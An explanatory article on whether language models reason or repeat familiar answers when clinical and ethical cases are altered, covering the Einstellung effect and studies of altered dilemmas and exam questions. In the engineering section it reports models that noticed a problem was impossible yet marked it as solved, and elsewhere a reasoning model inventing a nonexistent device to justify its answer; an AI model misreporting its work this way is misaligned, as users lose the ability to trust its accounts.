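# Familiar Patterns and Reasoning in Language Models' Answers to Ethical and Clinical Cases

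## What does it mean for a model to follow a familiar pattern instead of reasoning?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Doctors, students and patients give these models medical exam questions, descriptions of symptoms and dilemmas about consent. Much of this material, such as a textbook dilemma or a typical account of a heart attack, has been published many times, nearly always followed by the same conclusion. A model that gives the usual conclusion may have worked it out from the facts, or it may have produced the text that normally comes next. In an ordinary case both methods give the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. The difference becomes visible when a case looks ordinary but contains a detail that changes the correct conclusion.

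### How a language model comes to answer questions

Training starts with a network of numerical parameters set at random. Developers run text through it, mostly from the internet. At each position, the network assigns a probability of coming next to every token in its vocabulary (a token is often a whole word and sometimes a piece of one). *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I wrote a", after which a good model puts high probability on "letter" or "book" and low probability on "waffle". The training procedure compares the prediction with the token that did come next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable after the same opening. To get an answer from the finished model, a program picks a token using the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats.

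Models learn many skills from next-word prediction because internet text contains many kinds of work. Predicting what follows "In summary" gives practice in summarizing, and predicting what follows "17 + 34 =" gives practice in addition. Predicting the line after a list of symptoms gives practice in diagnosis, but also in guessing what medical writers tend to write, and next-word prediction does not distinguish between the two.

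Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training. One part, instruction tuning, aims to make the model behave as people want. Another part uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and the training makes the kinds of attempt that earn a reward more likely. A reward might be given for a correct final answer, for example. McCoy and colleagues left post-training out of their analysis. They conjectured that next-word prediction shapes the model more because it takes up far more of the training. That was a reasonable assumption for the models they tested, which included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. It is less reasonable now, because improvements in capability were coming increasingly from post-training by early 2026, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's international expert report.

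A chain of thought is the set of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Each new word depends on the text before it, so a fact written in an early step can affect later steps and the answer. Users can ask for a chain of thought in their prompt. Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought without being asked. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, citing that report, describes these models as generating and comparing several outcomes before selecting an answer.

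### A wording, a task or an answer can be frequent

A frequency effect is a change in a model's answer or accuracy caused by how often something similar appeared in its training data. McCoy and colleagues made "something similar" more precise by separating the frequency of a wording, of a kind of task, and of an answer. They used small puzzles with a fixed rule, where frequency should make no difference.

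GPT-4 was more accurate when the answer, the task or the wording of the input was more common. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the right result was a likely English sentence, and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. To test the effect of the task, GPT-4 was given two versions of Pig Latin, a children's game that moves the opening consonants of each word to its end. It scored 42% on the most common version and 23% on a rare one. To test the effect of wording, it was asked to encode sentences in a simple cipher that shifts every letter thirteen places. It scored 21% on likely sentences and 11% on unlikely ones.

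Wording mattered least, with little or no effect on most of their tasks. The clear exception was recalling the birthdays of public figures, which nobody can deduce from a name. The broad explanation is that a model's interpretation of its input is always somewhat uncertain, so its answer also depends partly on how likely that answer is in general. McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare things are harder for models than common ones, not that models cannot do them.

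In a famous clinical or ethical case, the opening lines, the task (pick the best option, say what the doctor should do) and the conclusion are all familiar. A standard case is a dilemma, question or patient description in its usual form, and the familiar answer is the conclusion that published text normally attaches to it. The familiar answer is right for the standard case. An altered case changes one decisive fact or answer option so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. The task and most of the wording are as common as before, but the correct answer is now a rare one.

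### When going with the frequent answer is a mistake

Relying on frequency is often right. A doctor who thinks of common conditions first will usually be correct. A patient who takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, has a real risk of bleeding into the brain, and a model that connects the drug with the bleeding has learned something true about medicine.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about a patient who takes an anticoagulant but has no brain. A brain bleed is therefore impossible, but it is one of the answer options, and the rest of the description would normally point to it.

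A model follows a familiar pattern instead of reasoning when it gives the familiar answer even though a fact stated in the case rules that answer out. This definition doesn't cover every wrong answer. A model that misses an obscure disease because its training data hardly mentioned it lacks knowledge, which is a different problem with a different remedy. Kim and colleagues tried to keep such gaps in knowledge out of their test by including only questions that a majority of three physicians thought reasonable for a new medical graduate.

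McCoy and colleagues found the same kind of error on a much smaller scale. They took likely sentences, replaced one word in each with an unlikely but grammatical one, encoded the results, and asked models to decode them. One correct answer was "their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Across such items, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one, even though the encoded text completely determined the answer.

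Deliberate reasoning, by contrast, means reaching an answer through steps that use the facts of the case, so that the answer changes when a decisive fact changes. An experimenter can test for this without looking inside the model by changing such a fact and checking whether the answer changes. A changed answer doesn't prove that the model reasoned, however, because the new wording may have matched another familiar case.

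### The water jars

Psychologists knew of this kind of error in people long before language models existed. In 1942, Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water using three unmarked jars, A, B and C. In one problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, pour off enough to fill A once, and then pour off enough to fill C twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100, or B − A − 2C. The same formula solves the next several problems. After those came problems that also have a much shorter solution, and one that the formula doesn't solve.

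| Problem | Jars A, B, C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | Short solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| Critical | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| Extinction | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

Luchins and Luchins (1996), in *Einstellungs-Effekte*, give the 1942 figures for 79 college students who had used the long formula on the last two practice problems. On the first two critical problems, 82% of their answers used it again, although subtracting one jar's volume from another's would have worked. Then 56% of the students failed the extinction problem, which the formula does not solve. Even after that problem, 64% of their answers to the next two critical problems used the formula.

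This is the Einstellung effect (Einstellung is German for "attitude" or "setting"), in which people persist with a practiced solution when the problem calls for another. The name covers two different outcomes. On the critical problem, the long formula still gives the right amount of water, though by a roundabout method. On the extinction problem the formula doesn't work, so someone who can't get past it finds no solution. The clinical failure defined above resembles the extinction problem, so the 56% is a closer parallel than the 82%.

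Relying on a familiar method can be rational when finding a better one takes time. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, pointed out that a practiced solver can apply a long formula in a few seconds, and would probably need more time to discover a shorter one. Binz and Schulz (2021), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung effect*, modeled a similar idea mathematically. Their simulated solver starts with preferences shaped by earlier problems and weighs the benefit of a better solution against the time needed to find it. They report that the model reproduces all the effects in Luchins's data. This is a good defense of habit as a general policy, but the habitual answer can still be wrong in a particular case, and in a clinic such an error can do far more harm than a few seconds' delay.

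Luchins believed that the number of practice problems made no difference beyond the first. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this by giving 81 undergraduates 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. With no practice, 76% used the short solution on both of the first two critical problems. This fell to 22% after one practice problem and 7% after forty. Success on the extinction problem declined later. It was 95% with no practice and 100% after ten problems, then fell to 75% after twenty and 43% after forty. Each group had only around a dozen people, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall decline is clear.

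The parallel with language models is suggestive at best. A famous dilemma appears in print far more than forty times, so training data might play the role of the practice problems. But the undergraduates acquired their habit in one sitting from a run of near-identical sums, whereas a model's training mixes the famous dilemma with an enormous amount of other text. The human effect also varies. Luchins and Luchins found that only 14% of a comparable group of 54 students in the 1990s failed the extinction problem. They suggested several possible reasons, including that more of these students were studying technical subjects and that schools relied less on drill.

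Doctors can make a similar mistake. *Mind the Trap* (Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran, 2012) cites research in which physicians were likely to overlook the correct diagnosis in cases that did not match their experience. This kind of error is therefore not unique to models, and a fair test has to include physicians' results on the same questions.

### Fast and slow thinking, and the limits of the comparison

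Medical authors often describe the problem in terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which contrasts quick, intuitive reactions with slower, analytical reasoning. According to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system, the book inspired a July 2025 study in which researchers rewrote a well-known riddle to say that the surgeon was the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. The comparison is helpful as a description of behavior, since the familiar answer does look like a snap judgment.

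There is much less evidence that the distinction between quick and careful thinking describes what happens inside a model. Nobody has identified a separate system for each in a language model. In a standard model, the same network with the same parameters produces both a one-word answer and the thousandth word of a chain of thought, but the latter has more text before it. A prompt that asks for careful thought makes the model write more, which may well help, but the same network still handles the case. McCoy and colleagues argue on more general grounds that researchers should treat language models as a distinct type of system and not evaluate them as if they were people.

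The water-jar results are also hard to explain with a two-system account. One two-system theory predicts that flexibility will fall with practice and then recover, because heavy practice eventually makes a method automatic, which frees the solver to reflect and override it. Crooks and McNeil looked for this recovery but did not find it, at least within forty problems.

A model can also write a long answer without deliberating. Kim and colleagues describe a question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. The usual response to a doubtful reading is to take it again, which made no sense in this case. The reasoning model o1 still recommended doing so, and justified this by citing a special forehead cuff that does not exist. The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contained the same invention. The example shows that extended reasoning can end up supporting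 the familiar answer. Because both models belong to the 2024–25 generation, it is little evidence of how often this happens with the models of late 2026.

People can be wrong about their own deliberation in much the same way. Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, describe an experiment in which expert chess players found a familiar five-move checkmate when a three-move one was available. The players reported that they were searching for a shorter mate, but eye tracking showed that they still looked more often at the squares involved in the solution they had already found.

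This definition raises three questions. The first is whether models give the familiar answer to ethical and clinical cases that exclude it, and whether the models of 2026 still do. The second is how to tell that following a familiar pattern caused a wrong answer, since ignorance, a misread sentence or a badly written question can all lead to the same option. The third is whether the failure matters in use, where patients' cases are not edited like exam questions and the common answer is usually right.

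## Do models answer the famous ethical dilemma or the case they are given?

The riddle about the surgeon has circulated since the 1970s. In its usual form, a boy and his father are in a car accident. At the hospital, the surgeon exclaims, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother, and people who miss this usually assume that surgeons are men.

The altered version in which the surgeon is the boy's father comes from *ChatGPT-o1 and the Pitfalls of Familiar Reasoning in Medical Ethics* (Soffer, Sorin and colleagues, 2024). This version also states that only the boy was in the accident and that his mother is a social worker, but the models still concluded that she was the surgeon.

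### The transfusion and the disclosure

The four researchers posted this work as a preprint in September 2024, and *npj Digital Medicine* published a later version in July 2025. They gave several models, including OpenAI's then-new reasoning model o1, lateral-thinking puzzles and medical ethics cases, each with a detail that ruled out the usual response.

A well-known dilemma in medical ethics concerns religious parents who refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. The familiar answer is that doctors should override the refusal. According to Mount Sinai, many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal when the case was altered so that the parents had already consented.

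In another standard dilemma, a patient withholds information that someone else needs, and the doctor must weigh confidentiality against the risk to that person. Soffer and colleagues altered such a case by stating that the patient had already disclosed the information, but the models still discussed the dilemma as if it were unresolved.

Some of these errors are worse than others. A wrong answer to a riddle harms nobody. A needless discussion of confidentiality wastes a doctor's time, even if every sentence in it is true. The transfusion answer recommends the wrong action. A doctor who followed it would treat cooperative parents as opponents and might go to court for no reason, although the child would still get the blood.

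The evidence is a small set of examples. Soffer and colleagues write that the models "frequently" fell back on familiar solutions and that o1 did only slightly better, recognizing the altered detail in a few instances. The preprint's text gives no failure rates, so we can't tell from it how often either happened. Mind Matters' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas* (2025), an article on a commentary site, quotes a passage from the journal version that mentions a supplementary table of results from running each question ten times on seven models. Repeated runs show how reliably a model fails on a particular question, but not how many other questions would cause the same failure. The same passage describes the printed examples as ones where models struggled, so they are not a random sample of altered dilemmas.

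Soffer and colleagues attribute the errors to heavily repeated training examples. This is plausible, but the preprint does not report how often each dilemma appears in training text, how results for famous and obscure dilemmas compare, or how people did on the same altered cases. The form of the question may also have contributed. People expect a puzzle in a riddle and a conflict in a request for ethical advice, so they may supply one when the case has neither.

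### Why a settled dilemma makes a good test

Most ethical dilemmas have no answer key, which was a problem for several of the same researchers in a companion project. In *Alignment of Large Language Models in Solving Medical Ethical Dilemmas*, a preprint revised in February 2025, Sorin, Glicksberg and colleagues gave 14 models five medical versions of the trolley problem. In the original problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. They asked each model for a yes or no ten times per dilemma and counted how often it chose the utilitarian option, meaning the one with the better overall consequences.

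The share ranged from 20% to 80%, with o1-preview at 44%. A good score is hard to define. Sorin and colleagues argue that some answers were plainly unacceptable, such as endorsing a limb amputation without consent. For much of the range, though, a reader who objects to an answer is disagreeing about values and cannot show that the model overlooked anything.

A famous dilemma may not have a familiar answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) sorts 1,000 replies that GPT-4o gave to a yes-or-no trolley question. The model clearly answered yes in 303 replies and no in 207, declined to answer in 436, and discussed the problem without committing itself in 54. The trolley problem is famous, but published discussions of it reach different conclusions. A test of whether a familiar answer persists needs a dilemma that writers usually settle in the same way.

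The altered transfusion case meets this requirement and also avoids the dispute about values. Ethicists may disagree about when the state should overrule religious parents, but they have to accept that parents who have consented are not refusing. A model that recommends overriding them has made a mistake about the facts of the case, which anyone can check. The test is narrow, because noticing the consent shows that a model read the case but gives little evidence of how well it would handle a real refusal.

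### Published dilemmas and new ones

Researchers can write dilemmas that no model has seen, instead of altering a famous one, and compare them with published dilemmas. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) did this with six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3.

Their first experiment used 12 short published cases. One was the Heinz dilemma, about a man who cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife. In another, a product reviewer must decide whether to criticize a harmful product, which would damage her relationship with the company. The models and 22 members of the public answered the same five questions about these cases. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons for them, recommended an action, and named any further information that might matter. The researchers then picked the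 best human response to each case, and 590 assessors compared responses in pairs without being told to look for any particular verdict.

Kilov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests, to turn these comparisons into scores. Each respondent gets a score β, and the probability that assessors prefer A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)). With the score for human responses fixed at zero, a language model that scores 0.33 would win about 58% of its comparisons with them, and one that scores −0.35 would win about 41%.

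On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five questions, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. The second experiment used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection, with 586 assessors. The researchers removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. In one case, Ethan visits a home to check whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The text mentions the warm weather, the recent rain and the sound of a train, along with three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. A reader has to realize that the children may need help, because the text never says so.

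The biggest change was in how well the models identified the morally relevant features:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | no significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

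Claude (−0.34) and Gemini (−0.17) also did worse than the public at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini did better at asking for missing information. The models were therefore weak mainly at picking out what mattered. The size of this weakness varied a good deal between models, and DeepSeek's deficit was small enough that it could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons.

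The second experiment also included responses from nine professional philosophers, with Kilov and colleagues again choosing the best one for each case. The philosophers' scores did not differ significantly from the public's on any question. Training in moral philosophy may not help with everyday cases like these, or it may help in ways that lay assessors can't recognize. If the latter is true, the scores partly measure what ordinary readers find convincing. The researchers acknowledge that differences in writing style may have influenced the assessors.

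### Was it the novelty or the noise?

Kilov and colleagues raise the possibility that the models did well on the 12 published cases because they had seen them in training. Comparing these cases with the new ones cannot establish this. Besides being unpublished, the new cases contained irrelevant detail and lacked words such as "harmful" that tell a reader what is at stake. To separate these causes, an experimenter would need published and new cases, each in a plain version and a cluttered one.

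The human baseline also changed. Different members of the public answered the second set of cases, and every score is relative to the best of their answers. If those answers were better than the ones in the first experiment, the models' scores would fall even if the models did just as well.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested irrelevant material separately by placing short stories about unrelated events, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral choices. When one option was clearly right, unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B less likely to pick it, by an average of 30 percentage points. Unpleasant and neutral stories differed by at most 9 points, so most of the drop came from adding any story at all rather than from its emotional content.

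This makes noise a credible explanation, but mainly for small models. Three of the four models that Shaw and colleagues tested with these stories had only three or four billion parameters, and the effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1. Shaw and colleagues also measured which action a model chose, whereas the models in the other study fell behind at listing relevant features. In a larger experiment on everyday conflicts, described next, adding a single irrelevant sentence made little difference to bigger models. The new cases had irrelevant details in nearly every line, so the effects could still add up. Nobody has varied how new the cases are while keeping everything else the same. The reversal is good evidence that tidy published cases make models look better than they are, but weak evidence that the models were repeating familiar answers.

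### Which rewordings change a verdict

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. All the posts dated from January to March 2025, which reduced the chance that the models had trained on them. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that it needed more information.

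Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote each post in 11 ways. Some rewrites made surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather. Others retold the story from a different point of view or added a remark meant to influence the verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all 100 preserved the central conflict. The rewrites produced 129,156 judgments.

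In a separate test, the researchers kept the story the same and changed how they asked for the verdict. The table gives the share of verdicts that differed from the original. The last three rows come from 100 unedited posts.

| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.5% |
| Remarks meant to persuade | 10.8% |
| First-person retelling without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Third-person retelling | 27.3% |
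| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

The models also changed their verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model, when given an identical post again. Surface edits therefore had little or no effect beyond ordinary randomness, but changing the point of view clearly had an effect. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts held under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

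The 55% figure needs some caution because, without an instruction to judge, the models wrote ordinary advice, which another model then had to sort into verdicts. Two people who did the same for a sample of 100 replies agreed only about two-thirds of the time. The other changes to the instructions do not have this problem. GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts and Claude changed 11% when the same words were moved into the system prompt, a message in which developers give a model its general instructions, even though this added nothing to the story.

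Remarks meant to persuade sometimes backfired. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault, but switched to blaming him when the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question. Across all the posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. These changes are less clearly errors than those caused by moving the instructions, because a person's attitude to a quarrel can be relevant to who is to blame.

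Verdicts were least stable where blame was hardest to assign. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts against the other party. It makes sense that a small push has more effect on a close call. A test's average flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many close calls it contains.

These results might also include a frequency effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that a casual first-person post and a formal third-person description can contain the same moral facts but resemble very different parts of the training data. The forum's readers usually side with the narrator, and a post written in the forum's language may lead models to do the same. When given the story in another form, the models moved from blaming one party toward blaming everyone or no one. The researchers did not measure how common each form was, so a frequency effect remains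 a guess. In McCoy and colleagues' puzzles, the frequency of the wording usually mattered least.

### Changing too easily and not changing at all

A model whose verdict depends on the narrator's point of view is responding to a change that doesn't matter. A model that overrides consenting parents makes the opposite mistake, because it keeps its answer even though the deciding fact has changed.

| What the experimenter changes | What the answer should do | Failure |
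|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | Stay the same | Instability |
| A decisive fact | Change | Persistence with the familiar answer |

A model can pass a test of whether its answers stay the same under rewording and still miss a change in a decisive fact, or the reverse. A model that recommended overriding the parents in every transfusion case would pass any test of rewording. A model that answered at random would give a different answer to many altered cases, so it might appear to respond to the decisive fact. A model can also have both faults, for instance by reacting to a change from "I" to "he" but not to a sentence about consent. The results on the Reddit posts therefore neither confirm nor contradict those on the altered medical dilemmas.

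Many details of a case matter morally without settling the question. For example, a law-abiding person might refuse to smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger but do it for their own sick child. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested such details in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They took 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, then made the benefit of breaking it explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the person affected a relative or friend.

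Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas shifted in the same direction by similar amounts. They responded most to personal relationships (12 points) and least to explicit benefits (8 points), whereas most models responded most to explicit benefits.

There is no correct size for these shifts, so they can't show that a model reasons well. They do show that models respond to more than a dilemma's general type, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that they only recite the usual answer. Recognizing a consideration on one side of an open question may still be easier than recognizing that a case no longer poses a dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer also found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed the rules more firmly than older ones and reacted less to context. That could reflect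 better principles or a more rigid default, and the study was not designed to distinguish between the two.

### Medical advice from newer models

Nobody appears to have published results for the altered transfusion and disclosure cases on models released in 2026. This is a serious gap because the original results come from first-generation reasoning models and their predecessors. Two audits from 2026 tested somewhat newer models on other medical dilemmas and examined how fixed their recommendations are.

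For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases with the help of a language model and had two physicians review each one. Each case offers two medically reasonable options that favor different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. The researchers gave every case to 12 models ten times each, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, all from the end of 2025. They also asked 25 physicians to choose once in each case.

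The models nearly always gave the same answer when asked about the same case again. The researchers measured the spread of answers with entropy, which is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they split evenly between two options. The median was 0 for 11 of the 12 models. For the physicians it was 0.855, which corresponds to 18 of the 25 choosing one option and 7 the other. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of replies still recommended one option.

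This comparison may make the models look more unusual than they are. The physicians' spread comes from differences between 25 people, while each model's spread comes from asking the same system repeatedly. A single physician who answered the same case ten times might be just as consistent. The models do differ in their scale of use, since one model with one set of tendencies can advise a very large number of patients.

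A model may answer consistently because it follows a default or because it responds to the case. To test which, Chandak and colleagues edited the morally important sentences and gave the new versions to three leading models. Asking again without changes flipped 3% of decisions, paraphrasing those sentences flipped fewer than 9%, and reversing their moral meaning flipped 23%, so the models reacted more to substance than to wording.

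However, 77% of decisions stayed the same after the reversal. Some of these may be cases of persistence, but there is no way to count them, because an unchanged answer may also be sensible. Both options were reasonable to begin with, and the reversed consideration doesn't always outweigh the rest. In the altered transfusion case, by contrast, an unchanged answer is wrong because the new fact settles the matter.

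The models' answers also differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did. Four models, including GPT-5.2, gave the patient's autonomy a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. If every model were repeating the same published conclusions, their answers would probably be more alike. However, the cases were new, and a model's firm default can come from its developer's training choices rather than from famous dilemmas.

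*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar audit. The researchers wrote 60 original dilemmas of about 18 words each and asked five models to answer each one yes or no, three times. GPT-5 gave the same answer all three times in 95% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in every case it answered. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest figure, 85%. The researchers had set the models' randomness setting to zero, so the high consistency is partly a product of the method.

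The models disagreed in 27 of the 59 cases that all of them answered. Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, which said yes only 17% of the time while the others did so 39% to 44% of the time. It also never changed an answer. A blanket habit of refusing could produce this pattern, but so could cautious and consistent judgment. Mitsuyama and colleagues set no correct answers and did not alter any decisive facts, so their results can't distinguish the two.

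The closest recent evidence on altered cases comes from engineering. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version made impossible by a changed value or assumption. Three recent models together failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem instead, and still marked the original as solved.

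This suggests that a model might also reach the familiar answer by noticing that the parents have consented, assuming that the user made a slip, and answering the question people usually ask. That reply would still be wrong if it left the user thinking that there was a refusal to override. But the model would have noticed the decisive fact, and the remedy would be to make it answer the question as written. Yang and Wang tried something similar by letting four models from one provider label a problem "flawed" and asking them to explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three solved fewer of the valid ones.

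## What happens when a familiar medical exam question is altered?

Medical exam questions are easier to study in large numbers than ethical dilemmas because they come with an answer key. A common source is MedQA, a public collection of multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the diagnosis, the best treatment or the next step. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave the MedQA test questions to 14 models in September 2026. The best two answered 94.7% correctly, compared with 87% for human experts.

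As with the dilemmas, a right answer doesn't show how a model reached it. The model may have recognized a question that many websites reproduce, or picked the option that best matched the description. Researchers have therefore altered the questions to see which changes make models fail.

### Replacing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and changed only the answer options, replacing the correct one in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. In March and April 2025, the researchers gave six models both versions of those 68 questions and prompted them for a chain of thought.

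| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% | 61.76% | 26.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% | 58.82% | 33.82 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% | 48.53% | 36.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 |

The article's text and table disagree about which models had the drops in the third, fourth and fifth rows, so the names in those rows are less certain than the numbers. The printed confidence intervals fit a set of 74 questions rather than 68 and are best ignored. Each question counts for about 1.5 points, so DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions. Still, every model did worse, and four of them answered at least 18 fewer questions correctly, which is far too many to attribute to chance. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops.

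Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on the original and altered questions, because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. They interpret the drops in score as a sign of pattern matching. They write that a system whose score falls from 80% to 42% when a familiar pattern is disrupted would be unreliable in clinics, where novel presentations are common.

But the altered questions contain no novel presentations. The patients are the same, and only the list of options is different. Because the familiar answer is no longer on that list, a model can't repeat it, as happened in the altered transfusion case, and can only err by choosing another option. A model that had memorized the original answer might even have an advantage, because it could notice that the answer was missing. The drops therefore show that the models depended heavily on seeing the right answer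 among the options, which is a different weakness from persisting with a familiar answer.

### Why "none of the other answers" is hard to choose

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) proposed the method in *None of the Others* as a way to separate reasoning from memory in exam questions on any subject. A correct option normally shares words or ideas with the question, so a model could find it by association. "None of the other answers" has no such connection, and a model should choose it only after ruling out the other options.

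They tested the method on MMLU, a public set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on the public set and 50% on the private one (a fall from 80% to 40% would be a 50% loss). Recall of particular questions is unlikely to be the main cause, because the models lost half their accuracy even on the private questions, which they can hardly have memorized. The larger loss on the public set is still consistent with some memorization.

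GPT-3.5 fell from 66% to 9% on the English version of MMLU. Random guessing among four options would have scored about 25%, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn from their training data that this option is usually wrong. If so, the result is a frequency effect, but the pattern comes from exam writers' habits rather than from medicine.

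Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, found further evidence that the option itself causes trouble. They tested 28 models on MMLU questions and saw large drops when "None of the above" was correct. When it replaced a wrong option instead, scores stayed close to normal. They then trained a small Llama model on questions of both kinds and compared it with the same model trained on ordinary questions only:

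| Type of question | Ordinary training | Training with "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard options | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| "None of the above" is correct | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| "None of the above" is wrong | 64.1% | 54.7% |

The figures come from the more effective of the two training methods. The model's score on standard questions barely changed, so it probably hadn't learned much more about the subjects. It chose "None of the above" more often, which raised its score when that option was correct but lowered it when another answer was. Much of the original deficit therefore seems to have come from a tendency to avoid that option.

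People also find these questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite research in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "None of the above" was the correct answer, a relative drop of about 32%. In the medical study, the relative drop was 10% for DeepSeek-R1, 17% for o3-mini and 47% for Llama. The students took a different test, so the comparison doesn't establish that the reasoning models did better than people would have. But the students' drop does undermine the claim that a reasoner's score should stay the same. Bedi and colleagues didn't test people on their altered questions, so it's unknown how much of the drop physicians would share.

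Klapproth's *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items* compared three versions of a test with 128 students and also found that "None of the above" made it harder, without significantly changing its reliability. *Evaluating the use of 'none of the above' in multiple choice testing* reports greater difficulty when the option is correct. However, people and models may struggle for different reasons. According to *A novel examination of none-of-the-above as it influences examinee item responses*, people tend to choose the option more often when it is wrong, whereas many models avoid it even when it is right.

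Correctly choosing "none of the above" also doesn't prove that a model knows the right answer. WashU's *For better multiple-choice tests, avoid tricky questions, study finds* (2018) advises teachers against the option partly because students can select it without retrieving the right information. Similarly, a model might correctly reject four treatments without knowing which treatment the patient needs.

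### When the second-best option becomes the best

Many medical questions ask for the *most* appropriate step, and several options may be reasonable to some degree. If an experimenter deletes the best option, the second-best may become a defensible answer. Tam and colleagues give an example from embryology in which the correct term for a developing animal is "a fetus". When that option is removed, "an embryo" looks like the best remaining choice because it names the preceding stage.

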